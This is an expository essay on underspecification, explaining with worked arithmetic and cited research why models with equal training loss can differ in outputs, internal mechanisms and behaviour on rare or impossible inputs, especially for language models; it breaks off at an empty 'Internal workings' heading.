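# Why Models with the Same Training Loss Can Be Different Functions, and What Comparing Their Outputs Can Show

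## What training loss measures, and what it means for two models to be the same

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Once the parameters have values, the model turns any input of the right format into an output. An image classifier takes the pixel values of a photograph and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list, for example 0.90 for "cat", 0.07 for "fox" and the remainder across the other labels. A language model takes the text so far and returns a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) shows a model that is given "So long and thanks for" and assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that".

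The learned function is the mapping a trained model computes from every possible input to its output. It covers far more inputs than anyone checks. A pet classifier also returns probabilities for television static or a photograph of a bridge, and a language model has a next-token distribution for any string of tokens, including gibberish.

### Loss

Training chooses the parameters. It starts from random values, runs the model on examples with known answers, computes a penalty for the errors, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, over and over. The penalty on one example is the loss. Image classifiers and language models both normally use cross-entropy, which on a single example comes down to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer:

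$$\ell = -\ln q(\text{right answer})$$

If the phrase above continues with "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, about 0.82, compared with −ln 0.08, about 2.53, if it continues with "that". Training loss is the average of these losses over the training examples. Test loss is the same average over new examples from the same source.

Models with the same average training loss can give different outputs, even on the training examples. Suppose there are two training examples and three models. Model A gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 on the first example and 0.2 on the second. Model B does the reverse, and Model C gives 0.4 on both. All three have an average loss of 0.916, because adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, and 0.8 × 0.2 equals 0.4 × 0.4.

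The loss on an example also doesn't depend on how the model divides probability among the wrong tokens, because the formula that Jurafsky and Martin give multiplies the term for every wrong token by zero. The model could put the 0.56 of probability it doesn't give to "all" on "the" or on "xylophone", and the loss on that example would be the same. Over many similar passages the loss would differ, since "the" is sometimes the right answer. The loss determines the outputs on the training inputs only when it is exactly zero, which requires probability 1 on every right answer. Networks that turn scores into probabilities in the usual way can approach zero loss but not reach it.

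### Where the examples come from

The training distribution is the source of the training inputs, together with how often each one occurs. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D’Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) formally describes the standard arrangement, in which a training procedure takes data from this distribution, fits a model, and then checks the model on held-out data from the same distribution. A good result supports conclusions only about average performance on future data from that source.

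The support of a distribution is the set of inputs that have a probability above zero. If a classifier is trained on one hospital's chest X-rays, a photograph of a dog lies outside the support of the training distribution, but the classifier will still return a diagnosis for it. "Out-of-distribution input" is a looser term that also covers inputs the source could produce but almost never does, such as an X-ray of a patient whose heart is on the right side.

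To compare two distributions, say those of two language models after the same text, researchers commonly use the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The KL divergence is zero only when p and q are the same, and otherwise positive. Swapping p and q usually changes its value, so it isn't quite a distance. The average cross-entropy loss over unlimited fresh examples equals the entropy of the data (the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove) plus the KL divergence from the data's distribution to the model's.

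Two models can therefore have the same expected loss and still differ. Suppose that real text continues a phrase with "all" half the time and with "the" the other half. One model gives "all" a probability of 0.7 and "the" a probability of 0.3, and another model does the reverse. Each has an expected loss of 0.78, of which 0.69 is entropy and 0.09 is divergence from the true distribution. The divergence between the two models is 0.34, nearly four times the divergence of either model from the true distribution.

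Two studies suggest that real training runs can also have near-identical progress curves without having near-identical outputs. A run's random seed is the number that fixes its chance elements, such as the starting parameters and the order of the data. *PolyPythias* (2025) describes 45 new training runs of Pythia, a family of small open language models, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Training went much the same way across seeds, apart from some outlier runs. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, then took five seeds per size and measured the average KL divergence between the resulting models on 4,662 tokens of held-out text. Between roughly steps 256 and 2,000, the loss kept falling while the models grew less alike. Afterwards the larger models slowly became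 more alike again, but the smallest never really did. Both the models and the text sample are small.

### Five senses of "the same model"

People use the phrase for at least five different things. From the weakest to the strictest:

1. Equal average loss. One number matches, for one set of examples.
2. Equal outputs on the tested inputs.
3. Equal outputs on all inputs, which is to say the same learned function.
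4. Equal internal workings. The same intermediate steps lead from input to output, though perhaps in differently labelled places.
5. Equal parameters. Every stored number matches, position by position, in the same architecture.

Each item on the list implies all those above it, although equal outputs on the tested inputs imply equal loss only on those inputs. "Outputs" here must mean the full probabilities, not just the predicted label. If two classifiers both correctly answer "cat", one with probability 0.51 and the other with 0.99, their losses are 0.67 and 0.01.

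These implications hold in only one direction. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) makes a similar distinction for changes to a network's parameters: a change that preserves the function also preserves the loss, but a change that preserves the loss can alter the function. One of its examples is a training method whose loss depends only on how the outputs for different inputs relate to each other. Rotating all the outputs together changes the function without changing this loss.

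### Different parameters, one function

The gap between parameters and function is the easiest to demonstrate. A hidden unit is a small intermediate calculation inside a network: it multiplies the input by a weight w, adds a number b, applies a fixed nonlinear function σ, and passes the result on with an outgoing weight a. A network with one layer of such units computes

$$f(x)=\sum_j a_j\,\sigma(w_j x+b_j)$$

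Let σ be the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and suppose the network has two units, with (w, b, a) = (1, 0, 2) and (−1, 1, 3). At x = 0.5 the network returns 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5. Swapping the units changes the stored list of parameters from 1, 0, 2, −1, 1, 3 to −1, 1, 3, 1, 0, 2, but the output stays the same at every x because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the same identity for a layer of any width.

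*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that a layer of n units has n! orderings, so ten units can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways that all compute the same function. With ReLU units, infinitely many more sets of parameters compute that function, because doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged. Comparing two trained networks parameter by parameter is therefore a poor way to find out whether they behave differently.

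A network's function sometimes determines its parameters up to this kind of reshuffling. Zhao and colleagues review proofs that it does for tanh networks, up to reordering and sign flips, under known conditions. ReLU networks can have further redundancy. For example, a unit with incoming weight 0 outputs 0 for every input whether its bias b is 0 or −1, and no reordering or rescaling turns one version into the other.

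### Different workings, one function

Swapping a network's units changes their positions but not the calculation. Two models can also produce identical outputs by different calculations. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) gives the clearest example, using addition on a clock face with p hours. One model stores a separate answer for each of the p² pairs of numbers, the other applies a single shared rule, and their predicted probabilities are identical for every pair. They respond differently to edits, however. Editing one stored answer can leave all the others unchanged, whereas editing the rule changes many answers at once. Lžičař counts the independent ways in which small edits can change the predictions, and gets p²(p − 1) for the table and p − 1 for the rule, or 100 and 4 on a five-hour clock. The count depends on which parts of the model one allows to change, and it can't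 be worked out from the predictions. Trained networks gave the expected counts, but so did untrained ones, so the count doesn't show what a network learned in training.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that each draw a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so the picture shows its output for every input. Visitors to a website bred one network by picking the images they liked over many generations. The other started from random weights and learned to copy that picture through ordinary training. The two pictures look the same, though their pixel values don't match exactly. In the bred network, the skull's left-right symmetry appears in early layers and persists, whereas in the trained copy it appears only at the final layer. Varying a single weight in the bred network can open the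 skull's mouth or make it wink, while varying one in the copy smears the image. The comparison shows that networks with nearly identical outputs can differ this much internally, but both networks are tiny, so it doesn't show how common such differences are in large models.

A model's outputs place some limits on its internal workings. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) considers models that compute a vector for each input and then score every label against it. If two such models have the same number of labels, vectors of the same length, and equal output distributions, and one meets a diversity condition (roughly, enough variety among its inputs and labels), then an invertible linear transformation maps one model's vectors to the other's. The layers that compute the vectors can still differ completely. Independently trained models almost never have exactly equal output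 distributions, so practical comparisons need a version of the result for models whose distributions are only close.

### Tested inputs and all inputs

The difference between the second and third items on the list matters most for what follows. *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (2025) treats equal output on every input as the weakest form of equality between algorithms, and even that is hard to establish. If there are finitely many inputs, one can in principle compare the outputs on all of them, but no general procedure can decide whether two algorithms agree on infinitely many inputs. Language models with a fixed maximum text length have finitely many inputs, but too many to compare in practice. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different texts of ten tokens each.

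People therefore compare models on a sample of inputs. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026), 50 models trained on a problem in number theory ended up with very different parameters, but any two of them agreed on 99.2% of test predictions on average. The paper concludes that all 50 are effectively computing the same function. That is a fair description for inputs like those in the test set, but extending it to all inputs needs further argument. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) warns against this step because high agreement may only mean that the inputs were easy to classify, and out-of-distribution inputs tend to amplify the differences between models.

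### Two claims, and who relies on them

Equal loss does not imply equal functions. The arithmetic above proves this, and a counting argument extends it to models that fit every training example perfectly. Whether training produces nearly the same function every time in practice is an open empirical question. D'Amour and colleagues popularized the term "underspecification" for the condition in which many different functions do equally well by the measure used to train and select a model. They observe that practitioners often treat models that do equally well by this measure as interchangeable.

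Agreement on tested inputs limits how much two models can differ on other inputs only if we know something about the models or how the inputs were chosen. Two straight lines that agree at two points agree everywhere, but arbitrary functions can agree at a million points and still differ at the next. Real models lie somewhere between these cases, and how much we can infer from a test depends on how many inputs it used, where they came from, and what we already know about the models.

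Anyone who approves, replaces or updates a model based on its scores relies on assumptions about what training loss measures and what makes two models the same. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that standard testing cannot assure the safety of widely used general systems, because networks with equal training performance can compute their outputs in different ways and so behave differently on new inputs. They also note the opposing view that machine learning has progressed this far by trial and error, without a theory of such differences, and may well continue to.

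The question of when two models count as the same also arises in regulation. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where needed to reduce risk, unless the model counts as "similarly safe or safer", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* adds that developers can also skip independent outside evaluation by showing that their model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply. To do so, they must show, among other things, that the two models perform comparably on benchmarks.

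## Why fitting the same data leaves the function open

Two models with the same training loss can differ for two reasons. The loss is an average, so the models may make errors on different examples. The training set is also finite, so even models with identical outputs on every training example can differ on any other input.

### Averaging

Take ten items, each with the correct label "yes" or "no". Classifier A gives the right label a probability of 0.9 on items 1 to 9 and 0.1 on item 10. Classifier B gives it 0.1 on item 1 and 0.9 on the rest. Both have the same loss:

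$$\frac{9\times(-\ln 0.9)+(-\ln 0.1)}{10}=\frac{0.948+2.303}{10}\approx 0.325$$

Both also get nine of the ten right, but they disagree on items 1 and 10. Their disagreement rate is 20%, twice the error rate of either. This is the maximum for two classifiers that each err on 10% of the items, because at least one of them must be wrong wherever they disagree.

Models can differ in many ways within that ceiling. On a test set of 10,000 items, a classifier's 500 errors could fall on any of about 10⁸⁶⁰ different sets of items, and its score would be the same. Anyone who has both models' outputs can easily close this gap by comparing them item by item instead of comparing the averages. No comparison on the training examples closes the second gap.

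### Counting the functions that fit

The second gap is easiest to see where every possible input can go on a list. Suppose an input is a string of n bits (zeros and ones) and the output is yes or no. There are 2ⁿ inputs. A function assigns yes or no to each of them independently, so there are

$$2^{2^n}$$

functions. Each labelled example rules out half of the functions that remain, namely those with the wrong answer on that input. After m different labelled inputs,

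$$2^{2^n-m}$$

functions still fit perfectly.

With n = 10 bits, there are 1,024 possible inputs. Suppose the training data cover 1,000 of them, which is far better coverage than real datasets usually offer. The other 24 inputs can have any labels, so 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 functions fit the training data perfectly. On any given unseen input, exactly half of these functions answer yes. Two of them picked at random disagree on 12 of the 24 unseen inputs on average, and only about 1.1% of them are right on 18 or more. With 30-bit inputs and a million distinct labelled examples, the number of functions that fit rises to 2 to the power 1,072,741,824.

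In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) trained on 64 of the 128 possible seven-bit inputs, which leaves about 2 × 10¹⁹ functions that fit the training data perfectly. A learner that picked one of these uniformly at random did no better than chance on the other 64 inputs. Neural networks trained from 1,000 random starting points also ended at many different functions, but training does not choose uniformly at random, and the networks did better than chance when the true function was simple.

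The same count applies to a fixed set of test inputs. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 10,000 test images. There are 10 to the power 10,000 ways to label them, and in principle a function that fits the training images perfectly could produce any of these labelings.

A network can often express most of these functions. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) gives a two-layer ReLU network that can produce any labelling of any finite sample, with two parameters per example plus one per input dimension. For the ten-bit problem, 2 × 1,024 + 10 = 2,058 parameters are enough to express all 16,777,216 perfect fits, along with every other function of ten bits.

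Cooper (2018) gives a similar construction in *The Loss Landscape of Overparameterized Neural Networks*. Cooper sorts the examples by their position along a direction in input space where no two coincide, and gives each example one hidden unit that switches on just before it and stays on afterwards. The first example then activates only the first unit, the second example only the first two, and so on. The units' outgoing weights can therefore be set in order to fit any labels, since each weight can correct the output on its own example without changing the outputs on earlier ones.

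Ordinary training can also reach very different fits to the same data if it starts from a deliberately bad point. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) first trained image networks on randomly labelled copies of the training images and then trained them on the correct labels. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet18 network reached 100% training accuracy with or without the random-label stage. Its test accuracy was 84.8% without that stage and 56.0% with it, so two such networks must disagree on at least about 29% of the test images. The networks matched in training accuracy but may have differed in training loss. The gap in test accuracy nearly vanished (94.7% against 94.2%) when training on the correct labels included randomly cropped and flipped images and a penalty on large weights, both of which are common.

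### Inputs that vary continuously

When the inputs are real numbers, the perfect fits are infinite in number, and it takes one line to write them down. Let f be any function that passes through the data points x₁, …, x_m. For any number c, the function

$$g(x)=f(x)+c\,(x-x_1)(x-x_2)\cdots(x-x_m)$$

passes through them too, because one of the brackets is zero at each data point. Suppose the data are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), and f(x) = x. Adding c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) changes nothing at 1, 2 or 3. At x = 4 the new function equals 4 + 6c, which is 10 if c = 1 and −56 if c = −10. A suitable c produces any value one likes at any single point outside the data.

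Requiring the function to be smooth doesn't determine it, because the added polynomial is infinitely differentiable. Collecting more points doesn't determine it either, unless they eventually fall in every interval of the line, however small.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem is about learning algorithms, which take in training data and return a function. It compares their expected error on inputs outside the training set. In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, Wolpert (1996) showed that, loosely speaking, for any two algorithms, the first has the lower expected error on as many possible true functions as the second does.

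*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) uses bowls of oatmeal as an example. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds, and each kind is either tasty or not. After someone has tried six kinds, four ways of labelling the other two as tasty or not remain possible. Whatever an algorithm predicts for those two, it gets both right under one labelling, one right under two labellings, and neither right under the last, so its error averaged over the four labellings is 1/2. This is true both of a sensible algorithm and of one that always predicts the opposite of the pattern so far.

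Even cross-validation, which chooses the algorithm that performs best on held-out data, does no better than "anti-cross-validation", which chooses the one that performs worst.

This conclusion needs several assumptions, and the contested one is the uniform average, which counts every labelling of the unseen inputs equally. Sterkenburg and Grünwald, building on earlier critics, object that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. If all labellings are equally likely, tasting more bowls never shifts the odds on the next one from fifty-fifty. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) denies that the theorem recommends a uniform distribution and treats that distribution as a mathematical tool. Wolpert argues that knowing only that the real world is non-uniform doesn't tell anyone which algorithm suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert is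 the one who must justify the uniform average. They keep a weaker result that doesn't need it, which is that every algorithm that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well.

The dispute doesn't affect the counting argument, because 16,777,216 functions fit the thousand labels however probable each one is. The uniform average matters only for the further claim that no way of choosing among these functions works better than any other.

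Wolpert's theorem also depends on counting errors only on unseen inputs. In the ten-bit problem, an algorithm that memorizes the 1,000 training labels has an average error of 50% on the other 24 inputs but only about 1.2% over all 1,024. Most of learning theory measures error over all inputs, which is one reason its positive results don't contradict the theorem.

The theorem also depends on the loss. It holds for losses like zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. It fails for cross-entropy, where less confident predictions have a lower loss when averaged over all labellings. With two possible labels, a model that gives each label a probability of 0.5 on every unseen input has an average loss of 0.69, while a model that gives one label 0.9 has an average loss of 1.20.

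Wolpert also proved in *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error* that a priori reasoning alone can't justify assuming any correlation between reproducing a training set and doing well on inputs outside it. Anyone who trusts a network because it fits its data is therefore relying on an assumption about the world, usually a reasonable one.

### Surfaces of perfect fits

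Cooper's main theorem applies to neural networks with more parameters than data points. If such a network has n parameters and there are d data points, the parameter settings that fit the data perfectly usually form a surface of dimension n − d inside the n-dimensional space of parameters.

With squared-error loss, the training loss is zero only if the network's output equals the target on every example. If the output is a single number, each example gives one equation in the network's n parameters. In three-dimensional space, one equation typically leaves a two-dimensional surface of solutions, and a second reduces it to a curve. In the same way, d equations typically leave n − d dimensions. A network with a million parameters and 50,000 training examples therefore has a 950,000-dimensional surface of perfect fits. If each output consists of ten numbers, each example gives ten equations,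 and the dimension falls to 500,000.

The theorem says "usually" because the equations can happen to be degenerate, but Cooper shows that an arbitrarily small change to the target values removes the problem. The theorem also requires the outputs to vary smoothly with the parameters, which rules out plain ReLU but not smoothed versions of it. The surface could still be empty, meaning that no parameters fit the data perfectly, so Cooper adds the construction described above. It guarantees at least one perfect fit when the last hidden layer has at least d units of a suitable kind.

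Two restrictions limit what the theorem implies for current systems. Cross-entropy never quite reaches zero in ordinary networks, so there is no surface of exact fits. Large language models also typically train on more tokens than they have parameters, so they don't meet the condition that n exceed d. The theorem applies much better to the image classifiers of its time.

Hebbar's 2022 essay *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* extends this analysis to imperfect fits. It defines a "behavior manifold" as a set of parameter settings that all give the same outputs on the training inputs, correct or not. Each training input removes at most one dimension, so these sets usually have at least n − d dimensions. They have more when the inputs impose overlapping constraints, which tends to happen when a network discards the information that distinguishes two inputs. If two inputs produce identical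 activity at some layer, they also produce identical activity at every later layer. The essay stresses that "behavior" refers only to outputs on the training set, so two models on the same manifold may behave very differently on other inputs.

A reader commented under the essay that behaviour can change while the loss stays constant. This is the averaging gap, and counting dimensions gives its size. Equal loss is a single equation, so it typically leaves n − 1 dimensions, while equal outputs on all the training examples leave n − d. In the million-parameter example with one output, averaging accounts for 49,999 dimensions and the finite data for the other 950,000. Hebbar replied that the averaging gap disappears at a perfect fit, because only one set of outputs has zero loss.

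### Why the dimension overstates the variety

*Underspecification in deep learning* (Phuong, 2021) separates two levels of underspecification. Many functions fit the same data, and many parameter settings compute the same function. Cooper's n − d combines the two, so the 950,000 dimensions should not be read as 950,000 ways for the function to vary.

The dimension of the solution set can be a misleading guide to how many different functions fit the data. Two small models, each with parameters a and b, show this when the only data point is an output of 2 at x = 1. The first model computes ax + b, so it fits perfectly whenever a + b = 2. These solutions form a line, and every point on it gives a different function. The second model computes abx and fits perfectly whenever ab = 2. Its solutions form a curve, which also has dimension 1, but every point on the curve gives the same function, 2x.

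*On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) gives a slightly larger example. Its network multiplies a two-number input by one 2 × 2 matrix and then by another, so it has eight parameters. The function depends only on the product of the two matrices, which has four numbers, and two data points in different directions determine that product. The parameter settings that fit the data perfectly still form a four-dimensional surface, because multiplying the first matrix by any invertible matrix and the second by its inverse leaves the product unchanged. The weights of transformers, the networks behind current language models, can be changed in the same way inside the attention layers, which compute how strongly each token draws on the others. Attention scores are computed from two sets of weights, and Zhao and colleagues describe how transforming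 these sets in opposite ways leaves every score unchanged. If the scores come from vectors of 64 numbers, the weights of each attention head (one of several parallel copies of the calculation) can vary along 4,096 dimensions without changing the function.

Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022), in *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks*, define the functional dimension as roughly the number of independent ways in which small changes to the parameters can change the function. It is always lower than the number of parameters, and it varies from one parameter setting to another. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, showed that its maximum for nearly all ReLU architectures is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units. Each hidden unit reduces the dimension by one because its weights can be rescaled without changing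 the function.

A network with ten inputs, 100 hidden units and one output has 1,201 parameters. Its functional dimension is at most 1,101, because 100 dimensions only rescale the weights without changing the function. If the network fits 1,000 data points and each imposes an independent constraint, 201 dimensions of perfect fits remain nearby. Up to 101 of them change the function, and the other 100 are the rescalings.

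The true figure can be lower still. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) lists further sources of redundancy. For example, if two units in consecutive layers are never on at the same time, the weight between them does not affect the output. The paper's experiments on randomly initialized networks suggest that this redundancy becomes more common with depth and less common as the layers and the input widen together.

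The range of possible inputs also limits how much these models can differ. Suppose a million-parameter network fits 1,000 of the 1,024 ten-bit inputs and only ever receives ten-bit inputs. Its perfect fits have about 999,000 dimensions, but only its 24 outputs on the remaining inputs can vary, so at most 24 of those dimensions can affect its behaviour. A low dimension doesn't mean that the models are alike, though, because 24 free yes-or-no answers allow nearly 17 million functions.

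### When the data do fix the function

Under ideal conditions both gaps close. Suppose the training data are unlimited and have full support, so that no possible input is left out. The expected cross-entropy loss is, as before, entropy plus KL divergence, with the divergence now averaged over the inputs:

$$\text{entropy of the labels}+\sum_x P(x)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\,|\,x)\,\|\,q(\cdot\,|\,x)\big)$$

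where P(x) is the probability of input x, p is the true distribution of labels for that input, and q is the model's. The entropy is the same for every model, and the divergence term reaches zero only if q equals p on every input. Any two models that attain this minimum therefore have the same outputs everywhere. In statistical terms, the function is identifiable: enough data would settle it. (For continuous inputs the argument also needs the outputs to vary continuously, because any single point has probability zero.)

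In the ten-bit problem, only one function fits the data once training has covered all 1,024 possible inputs. If inputs arrive uniformly at random, it takes about 3,800 draws on average to see 1,000 different inputs, and about 3,900 more to see the last 24.

Even then, the data do not determine the parameters. Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, studied two-layer networks with more units than the task requires, under the same assumption of unlimited data with full support. For a certain class of smooth units, and assuming that the smallest network able to do the task is unique up to reordering, they proved that the perfect fits fill whole connected subspaces and all compute the same function. The spare units either duplicate a necessary unit and share its outgoing weight, or cancel each other out. In an experiment, they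 trained 50 ten-unit networks on data from a four-unit network. All 50 reached a loss below 10⁻¹⁶, and all 500 hidden units were either copies of the original four or members of groups that cancelled.

The argument requires that the models can represent the true distribution and that they reach the minimum loss. Two models with equal loss above the minimum can still differ, as the two models that split their probability between "all" and "the" did. The rarer an input is, the further a model near the minimum can be from the true distribution on it. If a model's expected loss is 0.001 above the minimum, its divergence from the true distribution on an input with probability one in a million could be as high as 1,000. The loss sets no limit on the divergence for inputs with probability zero, and a language model's possible inputs include a great many strings of tokens with probability zero or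 very close to it.

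## Language models with the same test loss and different behaviour

Most strings of tokens have a probability of zero or very close to it, so language models with the lowest possible test loss can still behave differently on them. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that such models can differ in some of the abilities people value most, such as applying a rule to unfamiliar text and learning a task from examples in the prompt.

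### Prefixes that never occur

A language model's probability for a whole text is the product of its probabilities for each token given the prefix, meaning the text before it. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the KL divergence from the true distribution p to the model q splits into one term per prefix:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_s p(s)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\,|\,s)\,\|\,q(\cdot\,|\,s)\big)$$

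Here p(s) is the probability that a text begins with the prefix s, and the divergence on the right compares the true next-token distribution after s with the model's. As before, adding the entropy of the text gives the expected test loss. If the loss is an average per token, that sum is divided by the number of tokens.

If p(s) is zero, the model's predictions after the prefix s don't affect its expected loss. Suppose every text in the training distribution is a run of a's followed by an equally long run of b's, such as "ab" or "aaabbb". No text begins with "ba", so a perfect model gives "b" a probability of zero as the first symbol. A user can still type "ba" and get a continuation. One perfect model might stop there, while another adds a hundred more a's. Both have the same expected test loss, and no amount of data from this distribution will distinguish them. Reizinger and colleagues call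 this functional non-identifiability.

### An experiment with two rules

Reizinger and colleagues tested this with the same language, written aⁿbⁿ. It consists of all strings that follow two rules: the string has as many a's as b's (the equal-count rule), and no a comes after a b (the order rule). The prompt "abaa" already breaks the order rule, and no continuation can fix that, but a model can still satisfy the equal-count rule by adding "bb". Rule extrapolation means following one rule when the prompt has broken the other.

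The researchers trained small five-layer transformers on every string of the language up to 256 symbols long, then prompted them with strings of eight symbols. Only five of the 256 possible prompts, from "aaaaaaaa" to "aaaabbbb", can start a valid text, so the other 251 have probability zero.

They trained the models in three ways. Ordinary training used only valid strings. "Adversarial" training added invalid prompts with continuations that left one letter ahead by one, and "oracle" training added invalid prompts with continuations that evened the count. In both cases, the extra penalty applied only to the continuation, so that the models would not learn to produce the invalid prompts.

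| Training | Validation loss | Equal-count rule kept (mean) | Range across runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 43.7% | 33.9–62.9% |
| Adversarial | 0.0223 | 0% | 0% |
| Oracle | 0.0199 | 83% | 63.4–100% |

The figure for the ordinary models is an average over 20 seeds. The losses are only approximately equal. The ordinary and adversarial models differ by 0.0008, which is less than one standard deviation across runs, but the oracle models' loss is lower by a somewhat larger margin. The invalid prompts never appear in the validation data, so under the formula they cannot directly cause these gaps.

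Whether 43.7% is impressive depends on the baseline. Reizinger and colleagues put chance at zero, the score of an untrained network. A follow-up by an overlapping team, *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024), put it at 15.4%, the score of a model that picks every symbol at random. A model that stops immediately does better than both, keeping the rule 27.5% of the time, because 69 of the 251 invalid prompts already contain four a's and four b's. A linear model in the follow-up stopped immediately and got exactly this score. The ordinary transformers scored higher, but by much less than the comparison with zero suggests.

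The follow-up compared several architectures on six artificial languages, with five seeds each. On aⁿbⁿ, transformers kept the equal-count rule on 66% of the invalid prompts. The figure was 38% for LSTMs (an older design that reads text one token at a time), 44% for xLSTMs (an updated version of LSTMs) and 30% for Mamba (a newer design that also carries a running summary of the text). These are best scores rather than final ones, so they are hard to compare with the earlier 43.7%. The transformers extrapolated best even though they had the highest test loss of the four, 0.022 against 0.019.

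The ranking was different for a language of b's followed by an even number of a's. LSTMs (test loss 0.037) followed the evenness rule on every invalid prompt, while transformers (test loss 0.039) followed it on only 7%. The transformers also followed it on only 16% of valid prompts, so much of their difficulty was in following the rule at all, not in extrapolating it to invalid prompts.

### Prefixes that almost never occur

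Almost any string could appear somewhere in natural text, if only as a typing error or a quotation, so it is more realistic to assume that strange prefixes have a tiny probability than that they have none. Under that assumption, only one function reaches the minimum loss exactly, but functions that give very different outputs on those prefixes can come extremely close to it.

Reizinger and colleagues introduce the term ε-non-identifiability for this situation. A property of a distribution p is ε-non-identifiable if another distribution q lacks the property even though the KL divergence from p to q is at most some small number ε.

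A short calculation shows how small ε can be. Suppose a prefix occurs once in a billion tokens, and two models differ by 10 nats in their loss on the token that follows it. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural.) Ten nats is a factor of about 22,000 in probability, so one model might give the right token 0.9 and the other 0.00004. The effect on the average loss is

$$10^{-9}\times 10=10^{-8}\ \text{nats per token}$$

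Reizinger and colleagues report losses to about four decimal places, and the loss of their ordinary models had a standard deviation of 0.0011 across seeds. This standard deviation is about 100,000 times the effect of the rare prefix on the average loss. If one model's loss were 10 nats higher than another's on each of 100,000 such prefixes, their average losses would differ by only 0.001.

The test set would probably not contain the prefix anyway. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, measured validation losses on samples of 5,000 sequences. If each sequence had 2,000 tokens, a sample would have 10 million tokens and about a 1% chance of containing the prefix.

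An input this rare can still matter, because a service that processed a trillion tokens a day from the same distribution would receive it about a thousand times daily. A training set of ten trillion tokens would contain it about 10,000 times, so a large model may well learn the right response, but the reported loss wouldn't show whether it had.

#### In-context learning

In-context learning is the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt. After "Gandhi was Indian" and "Jefferson was American", a model with this ability completes "Einstein was" with a nationality. Xie and colleagues proved in 2022 that this ability arises under certain assumptions about the training text. In their setting, each document comes from a hidden Markov model, which moves randomly between unseen states and emits a token at each step. A hidden topic determines the probability of each move. A model that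 matches the distribution of these documents exactly will give the right answer once the prompt contains enough examples.

Reizinger and colleagues proved that a model can be arbitrarily close to the same distribution and give the wrong answer. Their proof starts from p, the distribution that does learn in context, and edits it:

1. Pick out the texts that have the form of a prompt with n examples, separated by a special delimiter token. Leave p unchanged everywhere else.
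2. After each of these prompts, change the probabilities of only the two likeliest answers. Replace both with their average, and then shift a little from the favourite to the runner-up. If the right answer had 0.6 and the runner-up 0.3, they might now have 0.44 and 0.46. The model's top answer is now wrong.
3. Multiply the divergence this causes after a prompt, about 0.058 nats in the example, by the probability that a text has this form.
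4. Show that this probability shrinks exponentially as n grows. The format requires a delimiter at n exact positions, and the chance of one at each position is at most some constant c below 1, so the probability of the whole pattern is at most cⁿ.

With c = 0.5 and 20 examples, fewer than one text in a million has the right form, and the total divergence is below 6 × 10⁻⁸ nats. Longer prompts can make the divergence arbitrarily small.

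The edit in the example is mild, since a model that samples its answers would still be right 44% of the time. Swapping the two probabilities completely would raise the test loss only slightly more. It adds 0.21 nats per prompt instead of 0.058, and the factor cⁿ shrinks that increase just as fast.

The theorem uses a different edited distribution for each prompt length, so it does not show whether one model could fail at all of them. The sum over prefixes suggests that one could. The increases in loss for successive lengths are at most a constant times cⁿ, and these add up to a finite total that is small if the edits begin at a large enough n. A more serious limitation is that real training text contains many lists, tables and worked exercises. Prompt-like passages may therefore be much more common there than in the theorem's setting, and failures on them would then increase the loss more.

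#### Internal workings

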